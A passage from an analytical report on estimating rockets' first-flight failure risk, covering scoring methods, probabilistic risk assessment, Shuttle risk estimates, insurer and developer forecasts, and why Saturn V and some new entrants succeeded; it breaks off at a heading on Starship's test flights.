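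The method was tested on the Centaur G-Prime, an upper stage designed for the Space Shuttle that later flew on the Titan IV. The stage received a total score of 4.20, based on design reviews from 1983 and a published history. Sixteen of the 21 past failures had scored lower, so the estimated failure rate was 16/359, or 4.46%. The stage actually failed once in 15 flights, or 6.67%. This count excludes a sixteenth launch, which failed before the stage could operate.

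Williams and colleagues considered this reasonable agreement, but 15 flights are too few to test such a forecast. One more failure would have doubled the observed rate to 13%, and one fewer would have made it zero. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 30%. The test was also not independent. Its one failure, the Titan IV loss of 1999, was among the 21 cases used to build the method, and the assessors knew how the stage had performed.

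The method is unsuitable for first flights because it would give even a rocket with the worst possible score in every category a failure probability of only 21/359, or 5.85%. The fourth N-1 had the highest total score among the past failures, 6.25, and all four N-1s failed. The sample hides the early risk by combining development flights, of which 8 of 16 failed, with operational flights, of which 13 of 343 (4%) failed. It also includes 92 flights of Ariane 5 but counts only the first as a failure, which leaves out the 2002 failure of the EC-A version.

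Williams and colleagues originally designed the scoring to show managers where a programme needed attention, and added the probabilities later. In the Centaur test, the scoring served that original purpose badly. The table compares the problems they identified in the original programme with those they found behind the 1999 failure. It omits two categories that scored zero both times.

| Category | Original programme | 1999 failure |
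|---|---|---|
| Testing of the whole system | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Engineering errors | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Systems engineering | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Process errors | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Hardware failure | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Too little time or money | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Programme management | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Software failure | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Communication between teams | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Use of independent reviews | 0.50 | 0.00 |
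| Total | 4.20 | 3.55 |

The totals are similar, but the individual scores are very different. A manager who followed the first assessment would have focused on communication and systems engineering and seen no reason to worry about software, which is where the fatal error occurred. Williams and colleagues attribute the mismatch to organisational changes, since the Air Force had taken over the stage from NASA and its manufacturer had a new owner. That is plausible, but such changes are common over the life of a rocket, so managers would have to repeat the assessment after each one.

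The scores also depend on who assigns them. All three assessors had worked at the NASA centre that managed the Centaur, and they blamed many of its problems on the centre that managed the Shuttle. They may have been right, but assessors from the Shuttle centre might have scored the programme differently.

### The same defects on successful flights

Investigators study these flights because they failed, which makes it hard to know whether the weaknesses they find predict failure. Suppose they examined the 22 failures among the 51 first flights since 2010 and found rushed testing in 18 of them. Whether rushed testing predicted failure would depend on how common it was among the 29 successful flights, which investigations of the failures would not show. If testing had also been rushed on 24 of the successful flights, the failure rate would be 43% with rushed testing (18 of 42) and 44% without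 it (4 of 9). If it had been rushed on only six of them, the rates would be 75% (18 of 24) and 15% (4 of 27).

Rockets can fly successfully with serious defects. Ariane 4 flew repeatedly with the unprotected calculation that destroyed Ariane 5. Two of the three possible causes of H3's failure also applied to the older H-2A, which had a long record of success. JAXA modified the H-2A too before its next launch. Falcon 9 flew 18 times with the type of strut that investigators blamed for its loss in 2015.

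Investigators can also miss defects that had no part in the accident. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concentrated on the guidance and flight control systems and did not review the whole rocket. On Ariane 5's second flight, in October 1997, the main engine caused more roll than expected and shut down early, leaving the payload in too low an orbit. The first flight had ended long before the main stage would have finished its burn, so it could not have shown how the rocket would behave then.

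Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The board noted that reviews in a programme as large as Ariane 5 deal with thousands of potential problems. Engineers had to choose among them without knowing, as investigators later did, which one would matter. Judging how useful a warning was also requires knowing how often engineers raised similar concerns about parts that then worked. Voskresensky's warning about the N-1 is stronger evidence than most because it concerned the lack of any full test of the first stage, and so did not depend on guessing which part would break.

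Williams and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias and the lack of successful cases. Their method in effect gives each of the 338 successful flights a score of zero, although they accept that many would have had some of the same problems. Fixing this would require scoring all 338 post-flight reports the same way as the accident reports, ideally with assessors who did not know which flights had failed.

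## Engineers' forecasts compared with flight results

Engineers can estimate a new rocket's chance of failure from its design, before its first flight. The standard method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), combines the failure probabilities of the parts according to how the parts depend on one another. For rockets, these estimates have mostly been too low, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

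### A PRA for a rocket with three parts

According to NASA's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a PRA covers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Suppose a simple rocket has an engine with a 1% chance of failing, a stage separation mechanism with a 0.5% chance of failing, and a guidance system with two computers. Each computer has a 2% chance of breaking, and the guidance system works as long as one of them does.

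If the computers break independently, the guidance system fails with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The rocket needs all three parts, so its chance of success is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9996, or about 98.5%, which leaves about a 1.5% chance of failure.

This calculation leaves out design errors. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the computers' shared software contains an error that will shut both down in flight, as happened on Ariane 5. The rocket's chance of failure rises to about 11%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the software.

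Engineers would probably have found and removed that error on a rocket that had flown many times, and 1.5% might be about right for such a rocket. PRAs understate the risk of first flights because analysts usually model mature rockets. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, add that new rockets have faults that affect several parts at once, because engineers can do only limited testing of the whole system.

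The input data can make forecasting errors worse. Guarro (2018), in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics*, explains that American launch companies have mostly taken failure rates from handbooks and software based on cars and other ground equipment, which never experience the vibration, shock and heat of a launch. In Guarro's example of a retired rocket, apparently the Titan IV, design calculations implied a 0.25% chance of failure without an upper stage and 1.5% with one. The actual failure rates were 5.1% and 12.5%.

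The gap is just as wide across many rockets. In 597 missions between 1981 and 2018, 37 launches failed because of a component failure, a rate of 6.2%. Estimates from handbook data were typically between 0.05% and 0.5%. Guarro found no evidence that any of the 37 component failures was a random breakdown, the only kind these estimates cover. That finding depends partly on definitions, as do the root causes in Williams and colleagues' study, but the difference between the predicted and actual rates does not. Many of the missions used mature rockets, so the handbook estimates were too low for later flights as well as first flights.

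### Cross and Vesely's count of early flights

Cross and Vesely based their estimate on launch records instead. According to their slides, the method grew out of work on NASA's Ares I-X test rocket and on range safety. They included the first two flights of new American launch vehicles since 1980, but only from developers with at least five earlier successful launches. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

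This is far below the FAA's 28% for experienced developers, mainly because Cross and Vesely counted every significantly modified version as a new vehicle. Their list has nine versions each of Atlas V and Delta IV, many of which differed only in the number of boosters or the size of the fairing. They also included second flights, because the results looked similar to those of first flights and combining them gave a larger sample.

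Cross and Vesely then divided the 15 failures by subsystem and used the rates to estimate the risk for a hypothetical two-stage rocket. In the table, "avionics" means the onboard electronics and software, and "thrust vector control" means the equipment that steers the rocket by changing the direction of its thrust.

| Subsystem | Failures | Number flown | Failure rate for each | Number on the hypothetical rocket | Chance that at least one fails |
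|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 2 | 151 | 1.32% | 1 | 1.32% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 | 203 | 0.99% | 3 | 2.93% |
| Solid rocket motors | 1 | 161 | 0.62% | 2 | 1.24% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 | 148 | 2.03% | 2 | 4.02% |
| Stage separation | 3 | 220 | 1.36% | 1 | 1.36% |
| Fairing separation | 3 | 149 | 2.01% | 1 | 2.01% |
| Thrust vector control | 1 | 512 | 0.20% | 7 | 1.36% |

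The chance that at least one of the three first-stage engines fails is 1 − (1 − 0.00985)³, or 2.93%. The whole rocket's chance of failure is one minus the product of the survival probabilities:

1 − (0.9868 × 0.9707 × 0.9876 × 0.9598 × 0.9864 × 0.9799 × 0.9864) = 0.134

Adding up the last column would give 0.142, which is slightly too high because it counts a flight twice if two subsystems fail. The estimate of 0.134 is higher than the overall rate of 10% because the hypothetical rocket has more engines than the average rocket in the data.

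The breakdown is less precise than it looks because each rate comes from only one to three failures. One more stage separation failure would have raised that rate from 1.4% to 1.8%. The seven subsystems account for all 15 failures, so the total leaves out any kind of failure that happened not to occur on these flights, such as a structural break-up.

The estimate is probably too low for a rocket that is new throughout. Most of the first-stage engines in the data were probably established models on modified rockets, so the 0.99% failure rate reflects years of earlier flights. A completely new engine would be riskier. Experienced developers' new designs failed on 27% to 28% of first flights in the FAA's count and the extended list, about twice the estimated 13.4%.

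### Flight credit

A new rocket should be safer than others on its first flight if it uses parts that have flown before or if its developer tests unusually well. Cross and Vesely account for this with "flight credit", which treats a well-tested part as if it had already flown a certain number of times. They first estimated that a rocket's chance of failure starts at 0.134 and, if every flight succeeds, falls to 0.070 after one flight, 0.024 after five, and 0.013 after ten.

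These figures match a Bayesian update of a beta distribution with a = 0.15 and b = 0.96, and do not measure how quickly past rockets improved. The prior has the weight of only about one flight, so ten successes cut the estimate by a factor of ten. A uniform prior would give 1/12, or 8%, after the same ten successes. A single failure on the first flight would raise the estimate from 13% to 54%. An estimate of 1.3% therefore seems optimistic for a rocket with only ten flights, especially since about 5% of all orbital launches have failed.

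Cross and Vesely suggest giving no credit for an average test and quality programme, and ten flights of credit for one that finds and corrects every hidden defect. Credit can also differ between parts of a rocket. In their example, the solid motors, upper-stage engines and their steering equipment have flown successfully on other rockets, and each receives five flights of credit. The first-stage engines, separation systems and avionics are new and receive none.

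| Subsystem | Without credit | With credit |
|---|---|---|
| Solid rocket motors | 1.24% | 0.35% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 4.02% | 0.49% |
| Thrust vector control | 1.36% | 0.87% |
| Other subsystems | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Whole rocket | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The 0.87% figure for thrust vector control appears to contain a small error. It matches a calculation that credits only three of the rocket's seven units, but four should receive credit. Correcting this lowers the figure to 0.71% and the total to 8.8%.

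The choice of credit, which depends on an assessor's judgement, matters much more. It can move the estimate for the whole rocket between 0.134 and 0.013. Cross and Vesely ask assessors to justify the credit with flight history and extra testing, but success on one rocket can be a poor guide to performance on another. An assessor in 1996 could easily have given Ariane 5's guidance units full credit for their successful flights on Ariane 4.

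Flight credit also provides a way to combine early-flight estimates with a PRA. Cross and Vesely use the formula

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × p₁

where p₀ is the PRA's estimate for the mature part, p₁ is the early-flight estimate, and f is the share of the early risk that remains after credit. Five flights of credit remove about 88% of the early risk for an upper-stage engine, so f is 0.12. If the PRA gave that engine a 0.1% chance of failure, the combined estimate would be 0.88 × 0.001 + 0.12 × 0.0203, or 0.33%. For the new fairing, f is 1 and the PRA has no effect.

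The formula avoids counting the same risk twice, but it works only if the PRA is realistic for a mature rocket. Guarro's comparison suggests that PRAs based on handbook data often aren't.

### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is the best-documented case of a badly wrong forecast. NASA had used quantitative risk analysis early in the Apollo programme, but the results were far too pessimistic. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that analysts chose deliberately high failure estimates for the subsystems, which together gave an alarmingly low chance of mission success. NASA turned away from the method, and a few years later its staff often quoted failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million with little justification.

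For early Shuttle studies, NASA told analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. One such opinion, which no formal analysis supported, was that a solid rocket booster had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given flight. The studies put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in several thousand.

Challenger broke apart on the Shuttle's 25th flight, in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones.

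The divide between managers and engineers was less clear for the main engines alone. NASA managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought it was 1% or 2%. The Rocketdyne engineers' estimate was closer to that of NASA's managers than to that of NASA's engineers, so technical knowledge alone did not ensure a realistic estimate.

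Feynman made a separate estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At about 500 seconds per mission, that is one failure in 500 uses of an engine, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

The boosters' record was even clearer. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

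NASA later recalculated the risk of the early Shuttle flights using what it had learned over 30 years. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put the recalculated risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. Orr (2015), who studied errors in the Shuttle's flight software, cites the same figure and adds that the risk from a catastrophic software error during ascent was only 1 in 600. A news report quoted by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

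| Estimate | Chance of losing the vehicle and crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, as reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Early analysis by Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers, as reported by Feynman | About 1 in 100 |
| Early analysis by Weatherwax | 1 in 35 |
| NASA's recalculation, first flight | 1 in 12 |
| NASA's recalculation, last flights | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses over the whole programme | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

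The accidents show that the managers were wrong, but not how high the early risk was. If the chance of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as the managers estimated, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights would have been only about 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 22%, and the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been 39%.

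NASA's recalculated risk may be somewhat too high. If each early flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, there was only about an 8% chance that the first 24 would all succeed. NASA may have been lucky, but analysts who know about two accidents could also overestimate how likely those accidents were. One loss in 25 flights is compatible with a risk of anywhere from about 0.7% to 20% per flight.

The recalculation also shows that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, mostly after the Challenger and Columbia accidents, rather than steadily as it flew. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because engineers had not dealt with the main sources of risk. But Benjamin and colleagues report that one change, a new way of applying insulating foam to the external tank that avoided using Freon, increased the total risk by about 80%.

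John Shannon, then the Shuttle programme manager, said that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. This is only partly convincing, because although nobody could have calculated the exact figure in 1981, Ullian's count of solid rockets was enough to rule out 1 in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon also cite a Bayesian analysis showing that near misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher risk.

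### Allowances for unknown risks

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the Shuttle's risk a careful analysis would have missed. They took NASA's recalculation and removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents, leaving only the risks that analysts could have known about in advance. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times as high as the part they could have known about.

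A thorough probabilistic risk assessment in January 1986 would therefore have seriously underestimated the risk, putting it at around 1 in 50 when the recalculated risk was about 1 in 10. The managers' figure was 2,000 times lower than that estimate. Most of their error came from relying on a number that no analysis supported, and only a small part from risks that a good analysis would have missed.

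Both accidents involved interactions between parts that testing each part separately would probably not have revealed. On Challenger, hot gas leaking past a seal in a booster damaged the external tank. On Columbia, foam from the tank broke a hole in the wing. Testing the complete vehicle in flight conditions can expose such interactions, but it costs too much to repeat often enough to prove that a failure is rare.

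Benjamin and colleagues made similar comparisons for uncrewed rockets. The initial risk was about three times the known risk for Atlas and about ten times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure. For Delta, the initial and known risks were about equal. Delta was based on the Thor missile, which had failed on 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, so engineers had already found many of the faults.

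From these cases, they suggest how much to raise a PRA's result for a new system. They would roughly double it where safety comes first and there is little time pressure or new technology. They would multiply it by about five where there is significant time pressure and new technology, and cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety. In the most extreme cases, they would multiply it by up to ten. A calculated risk of 2% would then become about 4%, about 10% or up to 20%.

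The multipliers are rough, since each comes mainly from one rocket family's first 75 flights. Benjamin and colleagues had no old PRAs for Atlas or Soyuz, and seem to have inferred the known risk from the failure rate after the steep early decline. If so, the "unknown" risk includes problems that engineers knew about from the start but took years to fix. Still, adjusting a new rocket's PRA with these multipliers is more realistic than leaving it unadjusted, which in effect uses a multiplier of one.

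### Insurers and prediction platforms

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate launch risk accurately. David Wade, an underwriter at Atrium Space Insurance, expects a failure rate of about 30% for a rocket's first and second launches and less than 5% by the tenth (Dowling, 2023, *What Are The Odds Of A Successful Space Launch?*). In Slingshot Aerospace's table of rockets since 2010, 25 of 65 first and second flights (38%) failed. Wade's 30% estimate is therefore a little low for new rockets in general, but close to the record of experienced developers.

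Wade has also noticed an unusually high failure rate on sixth flights, and suggests that quality control may slip as manufacturing becomes routine. In Slingshot Aerospace's table, three of the twelve rockets with at least five flights failed on their sixth. But one of the first ten flights is likely to have an unusually high failure rate by chance, so this is weak evidence of a real pattern.

These are general expectations based on past launches. Premiums for particular first flights would be a better test, but Wade gave none. Premiums must also cover an insurer's costs and profit. Insurers can avoid some of the uncertainty by making a quote depend on earlier flights. Wade said a quote for the third flight of Ariane 6 would probably apply only if the first two succeeded.

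Most questions about Starship on public prediction platforms have combined whether it would launch in time with whether it would work. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2023) asked whether Starship would reach orbit before 1 April 2023. The final forecast was 1%, but Starship did not fly until 20 April, so the result doesn't measure how well forecasters judged whether the rocket would work.

Metaculus' *In 2023, will SpaceX's Starship reach orbit?* (2022) attracted 344 forecasters. Their combined forecast ended at 1%, but over the life of the question it scored −54.8, the same score as a constant forecast of about 66% that Starship would reach orbit. A constant forecast of 50% scores zero on this scale. Journalists at Vox gave Starship a 70% chance of reaching orbit, according to the prediction-market page *SpaceX’s Starship will reach orbit*. Both forecasts were too optimistic, but they concerned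 the same rocket in the same year, so they count as little more than one error.

Differing definitions of success also make forecasts hard to compare with flight results. Good Judgment Open's *Will SpaceX's first Starship orbital flight test be launched successfully* (2023) required only that the first stage separate properly. The final forecast of 3% came after the rocket had failed, so it cannot be scored as a prediction. For the second flight, in November 2023, forecasters in Good Judgment Open's *Will SpaceX's next Starship orbital flight test be launched successfully* (2023) gave a 71% chance of success by the same definition. The stages separated, so the forecasters were right by that definition, but Starship did not complete its planned flight.

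### Developers' stated odds

Developers rarely publish a probability before a first flight. Elon Musk has done so for three SpaceX rockets.

| Rocket | Musk's stated chance of success | Result of first flight |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, June 2010 | 70% to 80% | Reached orbit |
| Falcon Heavy, February 2018 | 50% | Reached orbit |
| Starship, April 2023 | About 50% | Failed after four minutes |

The day before Falcon 9's first launch, Musk put the historical success rate of first flights at about 50%, according to The Space Review's *The Falcon 9 flies*. About six months earlier, he had given Falcon 9 the same 70% to 80% chance of success. *SpaceX founder weighs in on Falcon 9 launch readiness* (Clark, 2009) reports his reasons for departing from the base rate: SpaceX had become larger and more experienced, and much of the rocket's hardware, including the engines, had already flown on Falcon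 1. This is essentially an argument for flight credit, and his estimate is close to the success rate of experienced developers. Musk later gave Falcon 9's second flight about a 90% chance, Spaceflight Now reported, and it succeeded too.

Musk was less sure about Falcon Heavy. He felt it had a two-thirds chance of success but said the real figure was only 50% (Zipkin, 2018, *Elon Musk Couldn't Contain His Excitement About the Falcon Heavy Launch*). A stricter count of new rockets might exclude Falcon Heavy, since it consists largely of three Falcon 9 first stages side by side.

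The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. If Musk's forecast for Falcon 9 is taken as 75%, he scored 0.06 on that flight and 0.25 on each of the other two, an average of 0.19. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and giving all three rockets a 70% chance, based on experienced developers' record, would have scored 0.22.

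Three forecasts by one person are too few to judge how well developers forecast. If Falcon 9 had failed, Musk's average Brier score would have been 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. An analyst would need about 40 forecasts giving a 75% chance of success to tell whether such rockets really succeed only 55% of the time.

Developers' public statements may also differ from what they privately believe. Wall (2023), in *SpaceX's Starship has 50% chance of success on 1st orbital flight*, suggests that Musk was trying to lower expectations before Starship's debut. Musk had said in 2017 that he would consider it a win if Falcon Heavy got far enough from the pad to avoid damaging it. Feynman thought NASA's managers, by contrast, might have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to protect its funding. Musk gave Starship's first flight a 50% chance of success, and in the same interview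 he gave the rocket about an 80% chance of reaching orbit by the end of 2023. It did not reach orbit by then.

Some forecasts cannot be scored. Musk said only that Starship had a "decent chance" of reaching space on its second flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk*. Before Ariane 6 flew, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said heavy rockets have a 47% chance of a major anomaly on their first flight, according to Gizmodo's *Long-Awaited Ariane 6 Rocket Faces Tough Odds in First Launch*. He did not apply the figure to Ariane 6 by name. A forecast for that flight would have been hard to score anyway, because some counts list it as a failure and others do not.

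## Rockets that succeeded on the first flight

Of the 51 new rockets since 2010, 29 succeeded on their first flight. Proven parts, experienced staff, long ground tests and large budgets all seem to improve the odds, but Ariane 5 had all of these and failed. Some rockets have succeeded despite defects that could have destroyed them, so luck explains part of the success rate.

### The decision to fly a complete Saturn V

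NASA built the three-stage Saturn V to carry astronauts to the Moon, and at first planned to test it one stage at a time. The first flight, due in March 1966, would have had a working first stage and two inert upper stages, and the second flight would have added a working second stage. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, thought NASA would need at least ten uncrewed flights before anyone dared to launch a crew, according to his account in Smithsonian magazine's *We Built the Saturn V*.

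George Mueller took charge of NASA's human spaceflight programme in September 1963 and within two months scrapped the plan to test the Saturn V in steps. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told NASA's centres to fly the first Saturn V with all its stages working and a complete spacecraft on top. He wanted a crew on the third flight instead of the seventh. *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980) attributes the change mostly to time and money. Congress wanted to cut NASA's budget, and testing in steps would have taken four flights and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

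Mueller also had a good technical argument. Water takes up much less room than the same weight of liquid hydrogen, so a test rocket with water ballast in place of its upper stages would have been much shorter than the real one. It would have bent and steered differently, so its flight would have been a poor guide to the complete rocket's behavior.

The idea shocked von Braun's engineers. They had learned from dozens of V-2 test launches and the early failures of the Redstone and Jupiter missiles to change one thing at a time. One of them, Walter Haeussermann, objected that nobody could predict the success rate of such a flight. NASA officials had earlier expected half of the ten launches of the smaller Saturn I to fail, but none did. Mueller based his decision partly on the first four of those successes, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*.

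The Saturn V had all its stages ready to fire on its first flight, an approach NASA called "all-up" testing. This does not explain why it succeeded, because the Soviet N-1 was tested the same way and crashed on its first flight.

### Engine tests and costs

Unlike the N-1's builders, NASA fired every complete Saturn V first stage on the ground, running all five F-1 engines together for about 125 seconds. Each engine had already passed its own tests. On average, an F-1 ran for 650 seconds on the ground before a flight in which it had to run for about 150.

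The engine's designers had started from proven missile technology. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* describes how NASA insisted on scaling up existing engines to keep the design conservative. But the larger size created new problems. NASA's *Remembering the Giants* (2023), a collection of talks by the engineers who built the Apollo engines, describes them in detail.

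In the first year of F-1 engine tests, at reduced thrust, combustion became unstable in about 10% of firings. At full thrust, the instability damaged the engine in 11 tests and destroyed three engines. Engineers tried 15 arrangements of baffles and 14 designs for the injector, the plate that sprays propellant into the combustion chamber. To test each solution, they set off a small bomb inside the running engine, and the disturbance had to die out within 45 milliseconds. Engineers had also scaled up the oxygen pump from smaller engines, and its weak vanes destroyed four more F-1s.

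F-1 engines ran for more than 280,000 seconds, or nearly 78 hours, over the whole programme. In one series, engineers declared in advance which firings would count, and the engine completed the equivalent of 336 firings without a failure. That record is reasonably consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.9% per engine, or up to about a 4% chance that at least one engine in a set of five fails. This is unusually good evidence for a new engine, though it doesn't cover problems that arise only when five engines run together.

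Testing complete stages also caught mistakes in assembly. On the eleventh flight-model first stage, a mechanic had connected a hydraulic line without removing a cover plate. Fuel leaked and caught fire during the ground firing, and NASA lost two engines. Robert Biggs, who worked on the F-1, thinks the test probably prevented a disaster in flight.

The J-2 engine, which powered the upper stages, had undergone 1,700 tests by the end of qualification, using 38 development engines. Its former development manager, Paul Coffman, recalls that the schedule drove the programme and "cost was no object". By the end of June 1967, four months before the first flight, NASA had spent about $4.1 billion on the Saturn V, according to Bilstein's funding table. It had also spent most of a separate $900 million on engines for the Saturn family. For comparison, Musk had put about $100 million into the far smaller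 Falcon 1 by its third failure.

Saving hardware could justify only a small part of this spending. The first Saturn V cost $135 million and its spacecraft $45 million. If better testing had cut the chance of losing both from 50% to 10%, it would have saved $72 million on average. NASA had stronger reasons to test. It had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade and would soon put crews on the rocket.

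Even so, preparations went badly. In March 1967 NASA was working through some 1,200 problems with the first rocket. In June, inspectors found flawed welds in a second stage meant for a later rocket, and NASA had to take the first rocket apart to check for the same fault. A practice countdown that should have taken about a week took three weeks. The Saturn V finally lifted off on 9 November 1967. All three stages worked, and the third restarted in orbit as planned. Von Braun said afterwards that he had not thought such a flawless first flight possible.

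### The second Saturn V

The next Saturn V, on 4 April 1968, nearly failed. Near the end of the first-stage burn, the rocket began to vibrate lengthwise about five times a second. Two of the second stage's five engines then shut down early. The third stage reached a lopsided orbit, but its engine would not restart. Von Braun said the rocket could not go to the Moon with three engines out.

Engineers traced the engine failures to a thin fuel line that fed the J-2's igniter. The line had flexible bellows inside a metal braid. On the ground, the liquid hydrogen in the line was cold enough to liquefy air between the bellows and the braid, and the liquid air damped the vibration. In space there was no air, so the bellows shook until they broke. Engineers tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber, and all of them broke within 100 seconds. The other second-stage engine was working properly but shut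 down because a command to close a valve on the failing engine went to it instead.

The igniter line fault shows that the number of tests matters less than how closely they match flight. A single long test of the line in a vacuum would probably have found the fault, which hundreds more J-2 firings in air could have missed.

The lengthwise vibration had also occurred on the first flight, but it was weaker. It built up when the engines' natural rate of vibration came close to the rocket's. Engineers added pockets of helium to the oxygen lines as shock absorbers and replaced the igniter line's bellows with bends in the pipe. They tested both changes on the ground in August 1968, and in December the third Saturn V sent three astronauts around the Moon.

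William Lucas, who later ran the NASA centre that developed the rocket, wrote in the foreword to Bilstein's history that none of the 32 Saturn rockets failed. That is true only if the second Saturn V counts as a success. Von Braun argued that the 1969 Moon landing would have been impossible without all-up testing, and he was probably right about the schedule. But if the igniter lines had broken on the first flight instead of the second, people might now cite Mueller's decision as a reckless mistake, even though NASA would have made the same decision with the same information.

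### The Shuttle's first flight

On 12 April 1981 the Space Shuttle became the first rocket to carry people on its first flight, according to Supercluster's *STS-1 (Columbia)*. NASA had tested the engines and boosters on stands, shaken the assembled vehicle and landed a prototype as a glider, but it had never launched the complete system without a crew. The two astronauts had ejection seats, which they could use only in the first 100 seconds.

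The Shuttle, Columbia, reached orbit and landed safely two days later. But when the solid boosters ignited, a pressure wave bounced back and struck the vehicle. It pushed the body flap, a control surface beneath the main engines, well past the point where its hydraulics should have failed. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*, the commander, John Young, later said the crew would have ejected if they had known. He would have expected that much damage to make a controlled re-entry extremely difficult or impossible.

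The wave also buckled a strut supporting a propellant tank in the Shuttle's nose, according to the 1981 mission report quoted by Wu (2020). NASA's *STS-1 Crew Insignia* lists 16 lost heat-shield tiles and 148 damaged ones, and attributes most of the damage to the wave. A newspaper report from the time, *400 shuttle tiles damaged*, quotes a NASA official's count of 414 damaged tiles and five or six missing. Most of the 414 had only small chips or gouges, so the later count of damaged tiles probably left out minor marks, but that doesn't explain the difference in missing tiles.

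NASA solved the problem by changing the system that sprays water at the launch pad to absorb noise and pressure. The boosters, which NASA recovered from the sea to use again, were also damaged. *Space Shuttle STS-1 SRB damage investigation* attributes the damage mainly to a heat-protection curtain that failed during re-entry and stiffening rings too weak for the impact with the water. The damage raised doubts about whether reusing the boosters would make flights as cheap as NASA hoped.

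All this counts as one success in a tally of first flights. NASA later estimated that the chance of losing that flight was 1 in 12, which is consistent with the success, since a rocket with that level of risk would survive its first flight 11 times out of 12.

### New entrants that succeeded at once

New entrants can buy proven parts and hire experienced people. In his 2006 reply to Day's count of first flights, Hill argued that a rocket's pedigree includes the team as well as the hardware. He lists the Saturn V as having no pedigree, which seems too strict because a nearly identical version of its third stage had already flown three times on the smaller Saturn IB.

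The Chinese company Space Pioneer reached orbit with its first rocket, Tianlong-2, on 2 April 2023. The first-stage engines came from CASC, the state-owned group that builds the Long March rockets, and Space Pioneer's founder, Kang Yonglai, had worked in the state rocket industry. Space Pioneer developed its own engines for its next rocket, Tianlong-3. A first stage broke loose from its stand during a test firing in 2024 and crashed, and the rocket failed on its first flight in April 2026. The company was more experienced by then, so the contrast suggests that the bought engines had helped Tianlong-2. But Tianlong-3's much larger size could also explain the difference.

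Another Chinese company, Orienspace, launched Gravity-1 from a ship on 11 January 2024. All its stages and boosters burn solid propellant. Solid motors have no propellant pumps and far fewer valves than liquid engines, and China's missile programmes have built them for decades.

The table divides the new entrants since 2010 by propulsion and country to show whether solid motors matter in general. It includes the four Chinese entrants missing from Slingshot Aerospace's list.

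| Main propulsion | China: successes | Elsewhere: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Solid motors | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Liquid or hybrid engines | 1 of 2 | 2 of 11 |

New entrants that relied on solid motors succeeded in 5 of 9 first flights, compared with 3 of 13 for the others. If the type of propulsion made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five. Chinese new entrants succeeded in 5 of 8 first flights and those elsewhere in 3 of 14, a gap that would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The Chinese companies may have done better because they had access to the state industry's suppliers and former staff. But LandSpace and OneSpace also hired from the state industry and used solid motors, and their first rockets failed.

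The two most recent successes outside China fit the same pattern. India's Vikram-1 has three solid stages, and former engineers from the national space agency founded the company that built it. Jeff Bezos's fortune funded New Glenn, whose main engines had already flown twice on Vulcan. These advantages tend to come together, because a company with plenty of money can hire experienced engineers and pay for more tests. With only eight successes, we cannot tell which advantage matters most.

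### Starship's test flights

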